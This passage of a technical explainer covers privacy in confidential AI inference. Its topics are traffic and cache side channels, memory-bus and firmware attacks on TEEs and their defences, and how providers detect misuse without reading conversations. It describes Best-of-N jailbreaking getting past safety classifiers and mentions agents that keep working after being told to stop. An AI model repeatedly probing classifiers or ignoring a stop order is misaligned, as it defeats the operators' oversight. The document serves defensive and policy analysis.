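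Mirage uses a shared cache rather than separate caches, but sometimes hides the cache's effect on response time. An attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users rarely do. Mirage counts these continuations and, when there are too many, delays the whole reply by about as long as a cache miss would take. The GPU can serve other requests during the delay. In the paper's tests, this made three published attacks little better than guessing and allowed up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches. The attacker still learns something from the first few guesses, which Mirage does not delay.

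### What carries over to trusted hardware

Researchers tested the packet, speculative-decoding and prompt-cache attacks on ordinary services and servers, not on TEE-based ones. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of a simpler leak from a TEE. It ran language models in an Intel TDX virtual machine with an H100 in confidential mode, where the host can directly observe a prompt's length in bytes. The number of table lookups the tokeniser makes also depends almost entirely on that length. OTRO's system hides which table entries the tokeniser reads, a more serious leak that belongs with the hardware attacks, but the prompt's length remains visible.

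For the other attacks, the answer depends on what the service does with its packets and caches.

| Leak | Tested on | Would it affect a TEE-based service? |
|---|---|---|
| Packet sizes and timing | Commercial services over ordinary TLS, and test servers | Very likely, if it streams replies without strong padding |
| Speculative decoding | Research prototypes and a vLLM server | Very likely, if packets show how many tokens each step produced |
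| Shared prompt cache | SGLang servers | Yes, if customers share a cache inside the TEE |
| Prompt length visible to the host | Intel TDX with an H100 | Yes, shown directly |
| Shared NVLink connections | Multi-GPU servers and Google Cloud virtual machines | Unlikely if one confidential virtual machine has the whole server |

Meta's Private Processing avoids the cache attack by keeping no cache between requests, and Cohere avoids it by giving each customer dedicated machines. The accuracy of the other attacks on TEEs is unknown. Confidential mode changes the timing of each step, so an attacker would at least have to collect new examples from the protected service. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that nobody has systematically studied leaks from speculative decoding and key-value cache access inside TEEs.

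A compute provider is also better placed than the observers in most of these studies. It can record packets as they leave the server, before the internet adds random delays, and compare them with GPU activity.

### Padding, batching and other traffic defences

**Padding.** A service can add a random number of extra bytes to each token. This hides individual token lengths, but the randomness averages out over a long reply. Suppose a service adds between 0 and 15 bytes to each token of a 200-token, 900-character summary. The padding comes to about 1,500 bytes, and two times out of three it is within 65 bytes of that. An observer can subtract 1,500 to get a good estimate of the summary's length. In McDonald and Bar Or's test on GPT-4o mini, random padding lowered the attack's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, partly because it doesn't change the timing. They still think the attack is probably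 no longer practical at that level with current methods.

Padding packets to a fixed size is a stronger defence, but if that size is the largest possible one, most of the traffic is filler. Wei and colleagues found that this cut their attack's accuracy by 98 per cent and made the data in each packet 230 times as large.

For whole prompts, Lee and colleagues suggest a version with less overhead called bucketing, in which the client pads each prompt to one of a few standard lengths. For example, the hospital's software could pad records of up to 64 kilobytes to 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 kilobytes. An exact length can reveal up to 16 bits, but seven buckets reveal at most log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits. Padding at most doubles the size of any record longer than 1 kilobyte.

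The service can batch its output by waiting until it has several tokens and sending them in one packet, so the text appears in small jumps. McDonald and Bar Or simulated this and found that batches of five or more removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. For GPT-4o mini, however, the attack's score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 per cent. Alibaba's Qwen models already sent about 4.4 tokens per packet, and the attack still scored 99 per cent against them, so a provider has to test its own service.

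The hospital may not need streaming. If it receives the whole summary in one padded message, the packets no longer show individual tokens or steps, but the delay before the message still shows roughly how many tokens the model generated.

**Dummy packets.** The service can insert fake packets at random times, which keeps the reply fast but doubles or triples the traffic. This lowered the attack's score against GPT-4o mini from 98.1 to 93.3 per cent.

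**Fixed-rate sending** means that the service sends packets of equal size at equal intervals, whether or not it has new text. If it sends 500 bytes every half second and the model writes 10 tokens per second, a 200-token summary takes 20 seconds and 40 packets, or 20 kilobytes. Sending the 200 tokens separately, with 102 bytes of overhead each, would use about the same amount of data.

The overhead comes from hiding the reply's length. If some replies have 4,000 tokens, every reply has to last 400 seconds and use 400 kilobytes, even though the hospital can read a short summary as soon as it arrives. Otherwise, the length can be inferred from when the packets stop. Even then, the host can see when the GPU goes idle, unless the TEE gives the GPU dummy work until the 400 seconds are up.

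| Defence | Main cost | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Up to 8.7 times the data per packet in Wei and colleagues' tests | Timing, number of packets, approximate total length |
| Fixed-size packets | 230 times the data per packet in the same tests | Timing and number of packets |
| Batching | Text arrives in jumps | Total length and coarse timing |
| Dummy packets | 2 to 3 times the traffic | Enough for a partly successful attack |
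| Fixed rate and duration | Every reply occupies the connection as long as the longest one | That someone sent a request, and when |
| Separate caches | Slower first token and repeated GPU work | A customer's own cache hits, to someone watching its traffic |
| Relay | An extra company and a slightly longer route | Sizes and times, at both ends |

By November 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had told McDonald and Bar Or that they had fixed or reduced the problem. OpenAI and Microsoft use random padding, as Cloudflare does. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never replied. McDonald and Bar Or collected their main results before these fixes, so their scores do not apply to those four companies' current services.

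### Linking the relay's records with the host's

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apple's relay, like Meta's, protects users only while the two sides keep their records separate.

Suppose the relay records that the hospital's address sent 6,200 bytes at 10:03:12.40. The host's records contain no addresses, but they show when each request arrived, how large it was and which machine handled it. If the service gets 1,000 requests per second and forwarding takes up to 50 milliseconds, about 50 requests arrive within that delay. If sizes are spread evenly over 5,000 values, there is about a 1 per cent chance that any of the other 49 is the same size as the hospital's. Anyone with both sets of records can pick out the hospital's request and confirm the match from the size and duration of the reply.

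This shows which machine processed the patient's record, how long the record and summary were, and perhaps which model the hospital used, but it still doesn't reveal the record itself. If the relay passed on the address immediately, the service could also direct the hospital's requests to a compromised machine.

Padding makes the match less certain. With seven equally common sizes, about seven of the other 49 requests would look the same as the hospital's. The relay could also hold requests for up to a second and forward them in random order, which would leave about 140 candidates but delay each request by half a second on average. Neither measure helps much at night if the hospital is almost the only user. Other clients could send dummy requests to make up for the missing traffic, but the service would have to pay to process them.

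These measures work only if the records contain nothing but times and sizes. The relay and the gateway handle the same ciphertext, so if both keep a copy or a hash of it, they can match requests exactly, whatever the padding. A second relay run by a third company would prevent this if the client added a layer of encryption for each relay to remove. The first relay would see the hospital's address but not the ciphertext that reaches the gateway. Without a second relay, the hospital has to rely on the relay and the service being independent companies that delete their records quickly and don't share them.

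Access tokens can also link requests to the same device. In Apple's system, a device exchanges a long-lived token for one-time tokens, one for each request. Dittmar and colleagues examined the software on Apple devices and found that each one-time token comes with a random value, called a salt. Anyone who has the salt and both tokens can check that the tokens belong together, and so work out which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the machine that processes the request.

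Linking requests to the same client would undo much of the benefit of padding. If the host knew that ten requests came from one client, it would not need to identify each request separately. It could search the relay's records for an address that had sent something at all ten times, and the hospital's would probably be the only one.

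## Which attackers the protection stops and which it does not

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that promotes TEEs, sets a limited aim for them. Under its definition, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, reading the data in a TEE should be "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution" for the machine's owner or operator.

A TEE can meet this aim even if someone with enough money could break it. Suppose reading one server's memory for a day costs $100,000, mostly in bribes to a technician. If the server handles 1,000 patient records that day, each record costs the thief $100, probably more than it would sell for. If the server also holds the weights of a model that cost $100 million to develop, the attack costs a thousandth of that. The definition covers only data in use, not stored files or recorded network traffic.

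Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine, disk and network outside the TEE. The table applies this assumption to the hospital's record in a service where the encrypted connection ends inside the TEE and the client checks attestation. It omits metadata, which the previous section covered.

| Attacker | Stopped from reading the record? | Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
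| Curious administrator at the cloud company | Yes | The administrator has only ordinary remote tools | The hardware attacks below all require a malicious host or a device in the server |
| Compromised hypervisor | Partly | The processor sets up its protections correctly, and programs don't leak through side channels | Software-only attacks broke AMD's protection in 2026 |
| Other tenant | Mostly | The tenant doesn't control the host, and the processor has current fixes | Flaws such as Foreshadow exposed protected memory to other software until chip makers patched them |
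| Thief with physical access | No | Only locks, guards and cameras help | Four attacks since 2025, with parts costing about $1,000 or less |
| Chip maker, or anyone holding its keys | No | The hospital has to trust them | Researchers signed false reports with a key taken from an Intel machine |
| Malicious author of the TEE's software | No | Outsiders have to inspect the code and reproduce the build | A genuine TEE can run, and correctly attest to, a program that leaks prompts |
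| Supply-chain intruder | Partly | Reproducible builds reveal altered programs, but not altered build tools or chips | Outsiders cannot fully examine closed firmware or a finished chip |
| Court order | Depends on the order | The service keeps no readable copies | An order for stored chats yields nothing readable, but an order for access to the server amounts to physical access |
| Someone who only wants to deny service | No | None | The hypervisor can switch off the virtual machine at any time |

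### Attacks on the memory bus

Data travels between a server's processor and its main memory modules over wires called the memory bus. A TEE encrypts the data first, so someone who taps the bus gets only ciphertext. Even so, researchers have published four successful attacks since 2025. All four use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and records or changes the data passing through.

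The attacks exploit a compromise that chip makers made to encrypt more memory. SGX (Software Guard Extensions), Intel's older TEE, isolates a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel raised the memory SGX can protect from 512 megabytes on PCs to 1 terabyte on servers. In the process, server TEEs lost the checks that detect altered or outdated data.

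These processors also use deterministic encryption. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext while the key stays the same. If a memory location holds either "yes" or "no", an attacker sees a different ciphertext for each. Anyone who once learns which is which can read every later answer. Because the processor doesn't check whether the data is current, an old "yes" still decrypts correctly after the program has replaced it with "no".

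Battering RAM, published in 2025, uses a device that makes two memory addresses lead to the same place, so an attacker can reach protected data through the wrong address. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, says the device costs less than 50 euros. Intel accepts that the attack can read and write SGX-protected memory, and the attack also works on AMD's SEV-SNP. BadRAM, a similar attack from 2024, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, including a check for duplicate addresses at start-up, but Battering RAM evades that check.

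WireTap, also from 2025, only records traffic. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used it to match ciphertexts with their contents and forge SGX attestation. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the two devices at $50 to $1,000, with WireTap at the upper end. Both attacks were limited to DDR4, an older generation of memory.

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended WireTap to DDR5 memory, which current servers use. They tapped the memory bus for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a simple soldering iron; earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They extracted a key that certifies Intel's attestation keys, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, they took signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD had added a feature that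 hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone tapping the bus.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents an interposer that makes DDR5 memory silently ignore a write, so the processor keeps using old data. The parts cost $159, excluding labour, and the attacker needs one brief visit to install the interposer. An attacker who already controls the host can then run the rest of the attack in software.

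On Intel TDX, De Meulemeester and colleagues used DDRop to switch another customer's virtual machine into debug mode, which let the host copy its memory in plaintext. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, so at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation showed nothing unusual. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's SEV-SNP as more limited.

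| Attack | Cost of device | Hardware affected | What it exposed | Forged attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | DDR4 servers with SGX or SEV-SNP | Protected memory, for reading and writing on SGX | Intel says it puts SGX attestation keys at risk |
| WireTap, 2025 | About $1,000 | DDR4 servers with SGX | Attestation keys | Yes |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | DDR5 servers with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and a program's signing keys on AMD | Yes, for SGX and TDX |
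| DDRop, 2026 | $159 | DDR5 servers with SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP | Another customer's memory on TDX | Yes, on TDX |

### What a forged report allows

With the key extracted in TEE.fail, an attacker can sign a report on any computer, including one with no TEE. The hospital's software would find a valid signature, a fresh random number and the expected measurements, and would send the record to a machine whose owner can read it. Extracting the key from one processor can therefore endanger services that run on other, intact machines.

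This also affects GPUs, even though NVIDIA's accelerators keep their memory inside the chip package, where an interposer on a memory module cannot reach it. A forged CPU report removes the evidence that the GPU is attached to a genuine confidential virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation with a report from someone else's computer while running a language-model application without any TEE. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, this works because NVIDIA's reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine.

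A service can limit the damage by accepting only processors it knows, which is the purpose of Meta's log of genuine processors, described earlier. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports Meta's claim that WhatsApp's protections would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers. Meta did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from one of its real AMD processors.

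### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside the scope of their products' protection. Intel says its server memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and does not protect against altered or replayed data. It declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no planned mitigations. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA has acknowledged TEE.fail.

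For attacks like Battering RAM, Intel recommends an optional mode that adds cryptographic integrity checks. De Meulemeester and colleagues found that this mode would prevent DDRop from tampering with another customer's virtual machine. It would not prevent attackers from forging the measurement of a virtual machine they run themselves, which is enough to deceive a new user. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot replace the memory encryption in existing processors, so a full repair requires new chips.

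The security researcher HD Moore objected that the chip makers declare physical access "out of scope when it's the entire point". Customers often use a TEE because they don't want to trust the operator, and the operator has physical access to the hardware. The chip makers' position is more reasonable if the operator is a large cloud company and the customer fears an outside attacker. *TEE Anchor* points out that guarded data centres resist interposers better than other locations do.

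Some services now check that a processor is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only listed processors. Intel similarly suggests that platform owners identify their machines by the certificates they hold. These measures stop a hobbyist with a stolen key from posing as Google or Amazon, but they don't stop either company from opening its own servers. For the hospital, the TEE makes spying harder, because the cloud company would have to send someone to install a device instead of having an administrator type a command. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways to get physical access.

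### Attacks that need only software

Some recent attacks on AMD processors need no physical access, so they are a more direct failure of the protection a TEE is meant to provide. They exploit how the processor sets up SEV-SNP at start-up. A separate security processor inside the chip fills in the table that records who owns each page of memory. Its data travels over the Infinity Fabric, AMD's internal network, and the host's start-up firmware configures part of that network.

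Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) showed in *FABRICKED* that a malicious host can redirect this traffic so that the security processor treats a failed setup as successful. The host can then read and change the victim's memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reports a success rate of 100 per cent (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*). AMD's threat model treats the start-up firmware as untrusted because the cloud company controls it, so AMD cannot dismiss this attack as out of scope, as it did with the interposers.

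A second attack, XCA's *Mior* (2026), gets the same result by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes to a device that the attacker controls. Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* that Mior requires control of both the hypervisor and the start-up firmware. Skyfall, disclosed at about the same time, requires control of only the hypervisor. Skyfall can read data in a confidential virtual machine, while Mior can also change data and forge reports.

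*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. The attack extracts the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. AMD uses a different key for each firmware version so that an attestation report proves which version signed it. Someone with the seed can derive the key for the newest version and make an outdated machine look fully patched.

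These attacks were laboratory demonstrations on AMD hardware. They don't show that a cloud company has spied on customers this way. A curious administrator who can't change the firmware or hypervisor could not carry them out, but a company that decided to read its customers' data could change both.

### Side channels

A host can sometimes infer protected data from how a program behaves, without reading its memory. The CounterSEVeillance attacks did this by reading the processor's performance counters. Gloria Z explains that the counts can reveal secrets when a program's operations depend on the values it handles. For example, if a program does an extra multiplication for every 1 in a secret key, a host that reads the multiplication counter after each step can reconstruct the key.

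AMD's *SNPeek* describes a toolkit that automates the search for such leaks on SEV-SNP. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* covers another attack, which uses the hypervisor's controls for dividing cache and memory bandwidth among customers. For Intel, the TDXRay toolkit traces which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses.

Such traces could reveal a prompt during tokenisation. If the tokeniser's table has 100,000 entries of 16 bytes each, a 4,096-byte memory page holds 256 entries, and a 64-byte cache line, the smallest unit a processor normally fetches from memory, holds four. A host that sees which pages the tokeniser reads can narrow each lookup to 256 candidates. If it sees the cache lines, it can narrow the lookup to four, and the surrounding words would often show which one is right. AMD's *TDXRay* confirms that the toolkit works at both the page and cache-line levels.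 OTRO's system, mentioned in the previous section, prevents this leak.

Side channels can expose model weights too. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, a 2024 attack called HyperTheft extracted model weights by observing ciphertext.

AMD regards these side channels as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model. It advises developers to write constant-time programs, which perform the same operations whatever the secret is. Its Zen 5 processors restrict what the hypervisor can learn from ciphertext and performance counters. These defences help against a malicious hypervisor, but they don't stop an attacker with an interposer. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from a constant-time program on a Zen 5 processor with ciphertext hiding.

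### Settings that the measurement misses

A service can also leak data even when every chip works correctly. One common cause is an incomplete measurement. Suppose the hospital's service has a "log prompts" option that is normally off. If the TEE measures the program but reads the option from an unmeasured file on the host, the cloud company can turn logging on without changing the program's hash, so the hospital's check still succeeds.

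According to Gloria Z, the Trail of Bits audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing heavily emphasizes vulnerabilities caused by settings left out of the measurement. These settings include feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off, and the environment variables and arguments that a program receives when it starts. The remedy is to measure every setting that affects privacy, or to have the measured program reject unexpected values. Meta takes the first approach with its log filter, whose rules are part of the measured software.

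A model's measurement can have similar gaps. If a service hashes the weights without recording their shape, a 2×3 matrix and a 3×2 matrix that hold the same numbers in the same order get the same hash, although they compute different things. Gloria Z warns that checking the weights too early leaves a similar gap, because the software may convert them to a different number format before using them.

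NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute found the timing leak in the relay described earlier. Google judged the risk low because many people use the service at once, which makes it hard to match a request to a user. Neither audit's finding depends on a flaw in the chip, so a hospital that reads only the chip maker's security bulletins would miss both.

### Changes after launch, debug modes and old firmware

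The launch measurement doesn't show what an intruder changes afterwards. Tinfoil, a private inference company, reduces this gap with a small program that runs first. The program enforces a measured configuration file, checks the GPU's attestation and adds the results to the signed report. Many designs also leave out remote login, command shells and software installers because an intruder could use them to change the system.

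The host could also attack the TEE through the data it sends. The TEE may need to look up web addresses or contact a key service, and the host can impersonate the server that replies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a bug in the code that reads these replies could let the host run its own program inside the TEE. They recommend including as little outside software as possible and limiting which services the TEE can contact.

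A TEE's debug mode is useful for finding faults, but it lets someone outside inspect the TEE. If a key service will release the weights' key to a TEE in debug mode, the weights are effectively unprotected. The key service and the hospital's client should both reject any report that shows debugging switched on. This check would not have detected DDRop, because the attackers switched on debugging after launch and then restored the original settings.

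Firmware needs regular updates because researchers keep finding flaws. In February, AMD (2026) listed several in its server processors, including one in SEV firmware that leaves some data uncleared. AMD sometimes fixes problems it considers out of scope. For example, its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack on the security processor, and in December 2025 AMD released updates to address it.

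Fixes can be slow to reach servers, though. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined six common SGX flaws and found that hardware vendors took almost two months on average to distribute updates. During that time, a client that rejects unpatched machines could not use the service, while one that accepts them would send the record to a machine with a known flaw. Gloria Z argues that auditors should treat the old version as insecure as soon as a patch appears.

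### Diverting an attested connection

In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported a weakness in the combination of TLS and attestation that Meta and others use. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised machine. The client checks the legitimate server's attestation but encrypts its data for the compromised one.

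Linking the attestation report to the connection is supposed to prevent this attack, but none of the seven linking methods Sardar's team tested stopped it. SC Media attributes the flaw to the protocol's focus on which software is running rather than where. The attacker still needs a compromised machine, but one may be enough to attack users whom the service would have sent to other machines.

SC Media names WhatsApp's Private Processing among the affected systems. Meta's earlier assurance about impersonation concerned TEE.fail, so it doesn't establish whether WhatsApp resists this attack. An Internet Engineering Task Force working group is developing a standard for attested connections and is using formal verification to check the protocol's design mathematically.

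### Relying on the chip maker

Even without these flaws, the hospital has to trust AMD, Intel and NVIDIA with the keys behind every attestation. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify such a key could produce valid attestation reports for any software without having the chip. The attacker could be a dishonest employee, a thief who has broken into the company's key storage, or a government that can compel the company to cooperate.

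The chip maker also decides which firmware the processor accepts. According to Unmitigated Risk's timeline, Google found in 2025 that AMD was using an insecure hash function to check microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An attacker could therefore load malicious microcode without AMD's approval on machines running SEV-SNP. Outsiders found this flaw, but the closed parts of the design could still contain others, or a deliberate back door.

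Apple's rule that attestation must use two independent roots of trust also guards against a dishonest chip maker. However, it may not help if the CPU itself leaks data, because a second company's signature does not change what the CPU does. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders examine the security circuitry, but it is still hard to confirm that a factory followed the published design. Another option is a physically unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in each chip, so the maker doesn't have to choose and install one.

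The hospital may accept this risk, since AMD and Intel would lose a great deal of business if caught forging reports. Treaty partners may not, especially if the chip maker is based in a rival country.

### How the answers change without a full TEE

Homomorphic encryption stops most of these attackers, provided the hospital creates the key and keeps it on its own computers. An interposer in the server would record only ciphertexts, which the server itself cannot decrypt. Side channels reveal little, because the server performs the same operations whatever the record contains. As described earlier, the server can still return a wrong summary and can usually read the weights. The hospital's own computers, which hold the key, also become the most attractive target.

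For split execution, the table assumes a design such as SpliTEE or Talaria. Split execution still needs a TEE for the prompt, usually in the CPU, so the attacks on CPU memory still apply. Someone who reads that memory gets the record and the masks. If the masking works, the hospital doesn't have to trust the GPU's maker with the record.

| Attacker | Homomorphic encryption: can read the record? | Split execution: can read the record? |
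|---|---|---|
| Curious administrator | No | No, if the disguise holds |
| Compromised hypervisor | No | Sometimes, by attacking the CPU's TEE |
| Other tenant | No | Rarely |
| Thief with physical access to the server | No | Yes, from the CPU's memory |
| Chip maker | Not through the server's chips | The CPU's maker could |
| Malicious author of the server's software | No, but can return false results | Yes, if the program in the TEE leaks |
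| Supply-chain intruder | Only through the hospital's own hardware or software | Sometimes |
| Court order to the compute provider | No | Sometimes, if it includes access to the CPU |
| Someone who only wants to deny service | Can stop the service | Can stop the service |

With secure multi-party computation, a thief in one data centre gets only one set of shares, but a court with authority over all the companies involved could order each of them to hand over its shares.

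### Decrypting stored data later

An attacker can keep encrypted weights until someone steals the key or breaks the cipher, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Pattern Labs and Anthropic include quantum computers among the ways it could succeed.

The same applies to prompts in transit. In the Diffie-Hellman exchange described earlier, anyone on the network can record A and B. An attacker with a large enough quantum computer could efficiently compute the secret number a from A, then calculate the session key and decrypt the recorded conversation. Using new secrets for each session doesn't help, because each recording contains everything needed to attack that session.

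AES with 256-bit keys is less exposed to quantum attack than Diffie-Hellman, since the best-known quantum search would still need about 2¹²⁸ steps to find the key. Services can replace Diffie-Hellman with post-quantum key exchange, which relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently, but this protects only new traffic. Homomorphic encryption schemes such as CKKS rely on similar problems, but the hospital's data would still be exposed if, years later, someone found a better way to solve them or stole the hospital's secret key.

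How long split execution protects data depends on the masking method. If the TEE uses truly random masks once and then erases them, as in Slalom's method, no future computer can recover the secret from the masked numbers alone. If it generates the masks from a short key, the protection lasts only as long as the generator stays secure. SpliTEE and Talaria rely partly on the fact that known attacks have failed, so someone who keeps the masked data can try again whenever a better attack appears.

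How much a future quantum attack matters depends on how long the data stays sensitive. If one becomes practical in 20 years, today's model weights will probably be worthless, but exposing a genetic diagnosis could still affect the patient and perhaps the patient's children.

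## Detecting misuse when the operator cannot read the conversation

Model owners examine prompts and replies to find people seeking help with cyberattacks, weapons or fraud, and AI agents that go beyond their instructions. This monitoring conflicts with privacy when a service hides conversations from the model owner as well as the cloud company, as every deployed system compared earlier aims to do.

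The laboratory can still run automatic checks inside the TEE, where the text must be decrypted for the model anyway. But its staff cannot read a suspicious conversation, and if the service deletes everything after each reply, no program can compare one conversation with the next. The laboratory can do even less under homomorphic encryption, because although a server could run the check on encrypted text, only the hospital has the key to decrypt the result.

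### Checks inside the TEE

A classifier is a model trained to sort text into categories, such as ordinary questions and requests for malicious code. The program in the TEE passes each prompt and reply to the classifier, which returns a score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the program can block the reply or send out a flag.

When a classifier blocks a request, the attacker learns that the attempt failed and can try again, but the laboratory learns nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists Best-of-N jailbreaking as a threat, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. If each variation independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting past the classifier, 300 attempts give a 95 per cent chance that at least one does (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A classifier that checks each request separately doesn't take the earlier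 failed attempts into account.

A flag that records one of eight categories of misuse and one of four levels of severity needs only five bits, so the program cannot fit a patient's record into it. But five bits can still reveal something sensitive, depending on what the classifier looks for. If someone trained the classifier to flag HIV diagnoses, the laboratory would learn which records mention HIV.

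Flags can have consequences even if nobody reads the text. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Anthropic keeps classifier results even for customers whose prompts and replies it does not store, so a flag can remain on record when the text that triggered it is gone and nobody can check whether it was justified.

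### Patterns across many requests

Some misuse is visible only across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. OpenAI also wants to catch attackers who coordinate across accounts, and agents that keep working after someone has told them to stop.

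To find such patterns, a system has to store some information from one request to the next. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia making this point about services that promise to retain no data. The stored record could be the full text, a summary or just a count of flags, and the laboratory, the customer or a TEE could keep it.

The system also has to link requests from the same person. Relays and anonymous tokens are designed to prevent this, so a service that uses them cannot easily add up one person's flags. The two systems described next avoid the problem because they serve business customers with identifiable accounts. OpenAI's system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

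### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies for 30 days for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when an automated system flags a conversation, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the policy difficult to accept.

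OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It extends OpenAI's existing automated checks from single requests to groups of related ones. A hospital that used it would go through these steps:

1. The hospital stores its conversations on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI also announced an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that the hospital controls and OpenAI's staff do not have.
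2. OpenAI's automated systems review related conversations for signs of misuse.
3. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The hospital receives the full alert.
4. OpenAI uses its signal to decide whether to act against the account.
5. The hospital investigates with its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

The hospital therefore gives up some privacy when it appeals. It may have to show OpenAI a patient's record to prove that a conversation was harmless, although it could remove the patient's name first.

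OpenAI now distinguishes three arrangements in its developer documentation. Under Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing, the customer must provide the storage. Under Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, OpenAI keeps encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and its staff do not review them unless the law requires it. These logs may include flagged content and a sample of other requests. Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep conversations that its classifiers flag, and its employees may read them. After written notice, OpenAI may move specific customers to either of the last two arrangements for particular models, but it may move them to Safety Retention only when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

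Even under Zero Data Retention, OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material and has people review them, because American law requires it to report apparent cases.

The customer's keys protect conversations in storage, but the automated systems need plaintext to review them. OpenAI promises that its personnel cannot see the content, but doesn't mention TEEs or attestation in its announcement. A customer relying on the announcement therefore has only OpenAI's word for what the reviewing programs do with the text. The announcement also doesn't address whether a cloud company running those programs could read their memory.

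OpenAI's separate product, Private Inference, is meant to protect data during computation. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, Private Inference and Private Safety Processing belong to a package called Private Intelligence, and OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. A service could combine the two by running the review inside a trusted execution environment (TEE).

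### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic responded to its customers' objections with a similar system, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store conversations in its own account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login details. Anything they flag goes to the customer, whose staff investigate.

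Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a hospital has to turn on all three for full protection. Without fully automated review, Anthropic's employees can presumably still read flagged conversations. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the hospital pays its cloud company for the storage. By late November, business customers could use a beta version.

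If the hospital stores both its conversations and the encryption key with the cloud company that runs the model, that company could bypass the access rules, just as it could if it held the key to a model's weights. The conversations would then be hidden from Anthropic's staff but not fully from the cloud company.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are stored | Who may read flagged text | What the model owner learns |
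|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer | Category and severity |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI's infrastructure, encrypted | The customer, and OpenAI's staff if the law requires it | Category and severity |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff | The flagged text |
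| Anthropic, 30-day retention | Anthropic or the cloud company | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The flagged text |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | The customer's cloud account | The customer | Not specified in the announcement |

On enforcement, OpenAI says it uses the signal to decide whether to act. Anthropic says the customer's staff take over once they receive a flag, but does not explain what happens if the customer ignores the flag.

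### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. It then produces

- 100 × 0.9 = 90 correct flags
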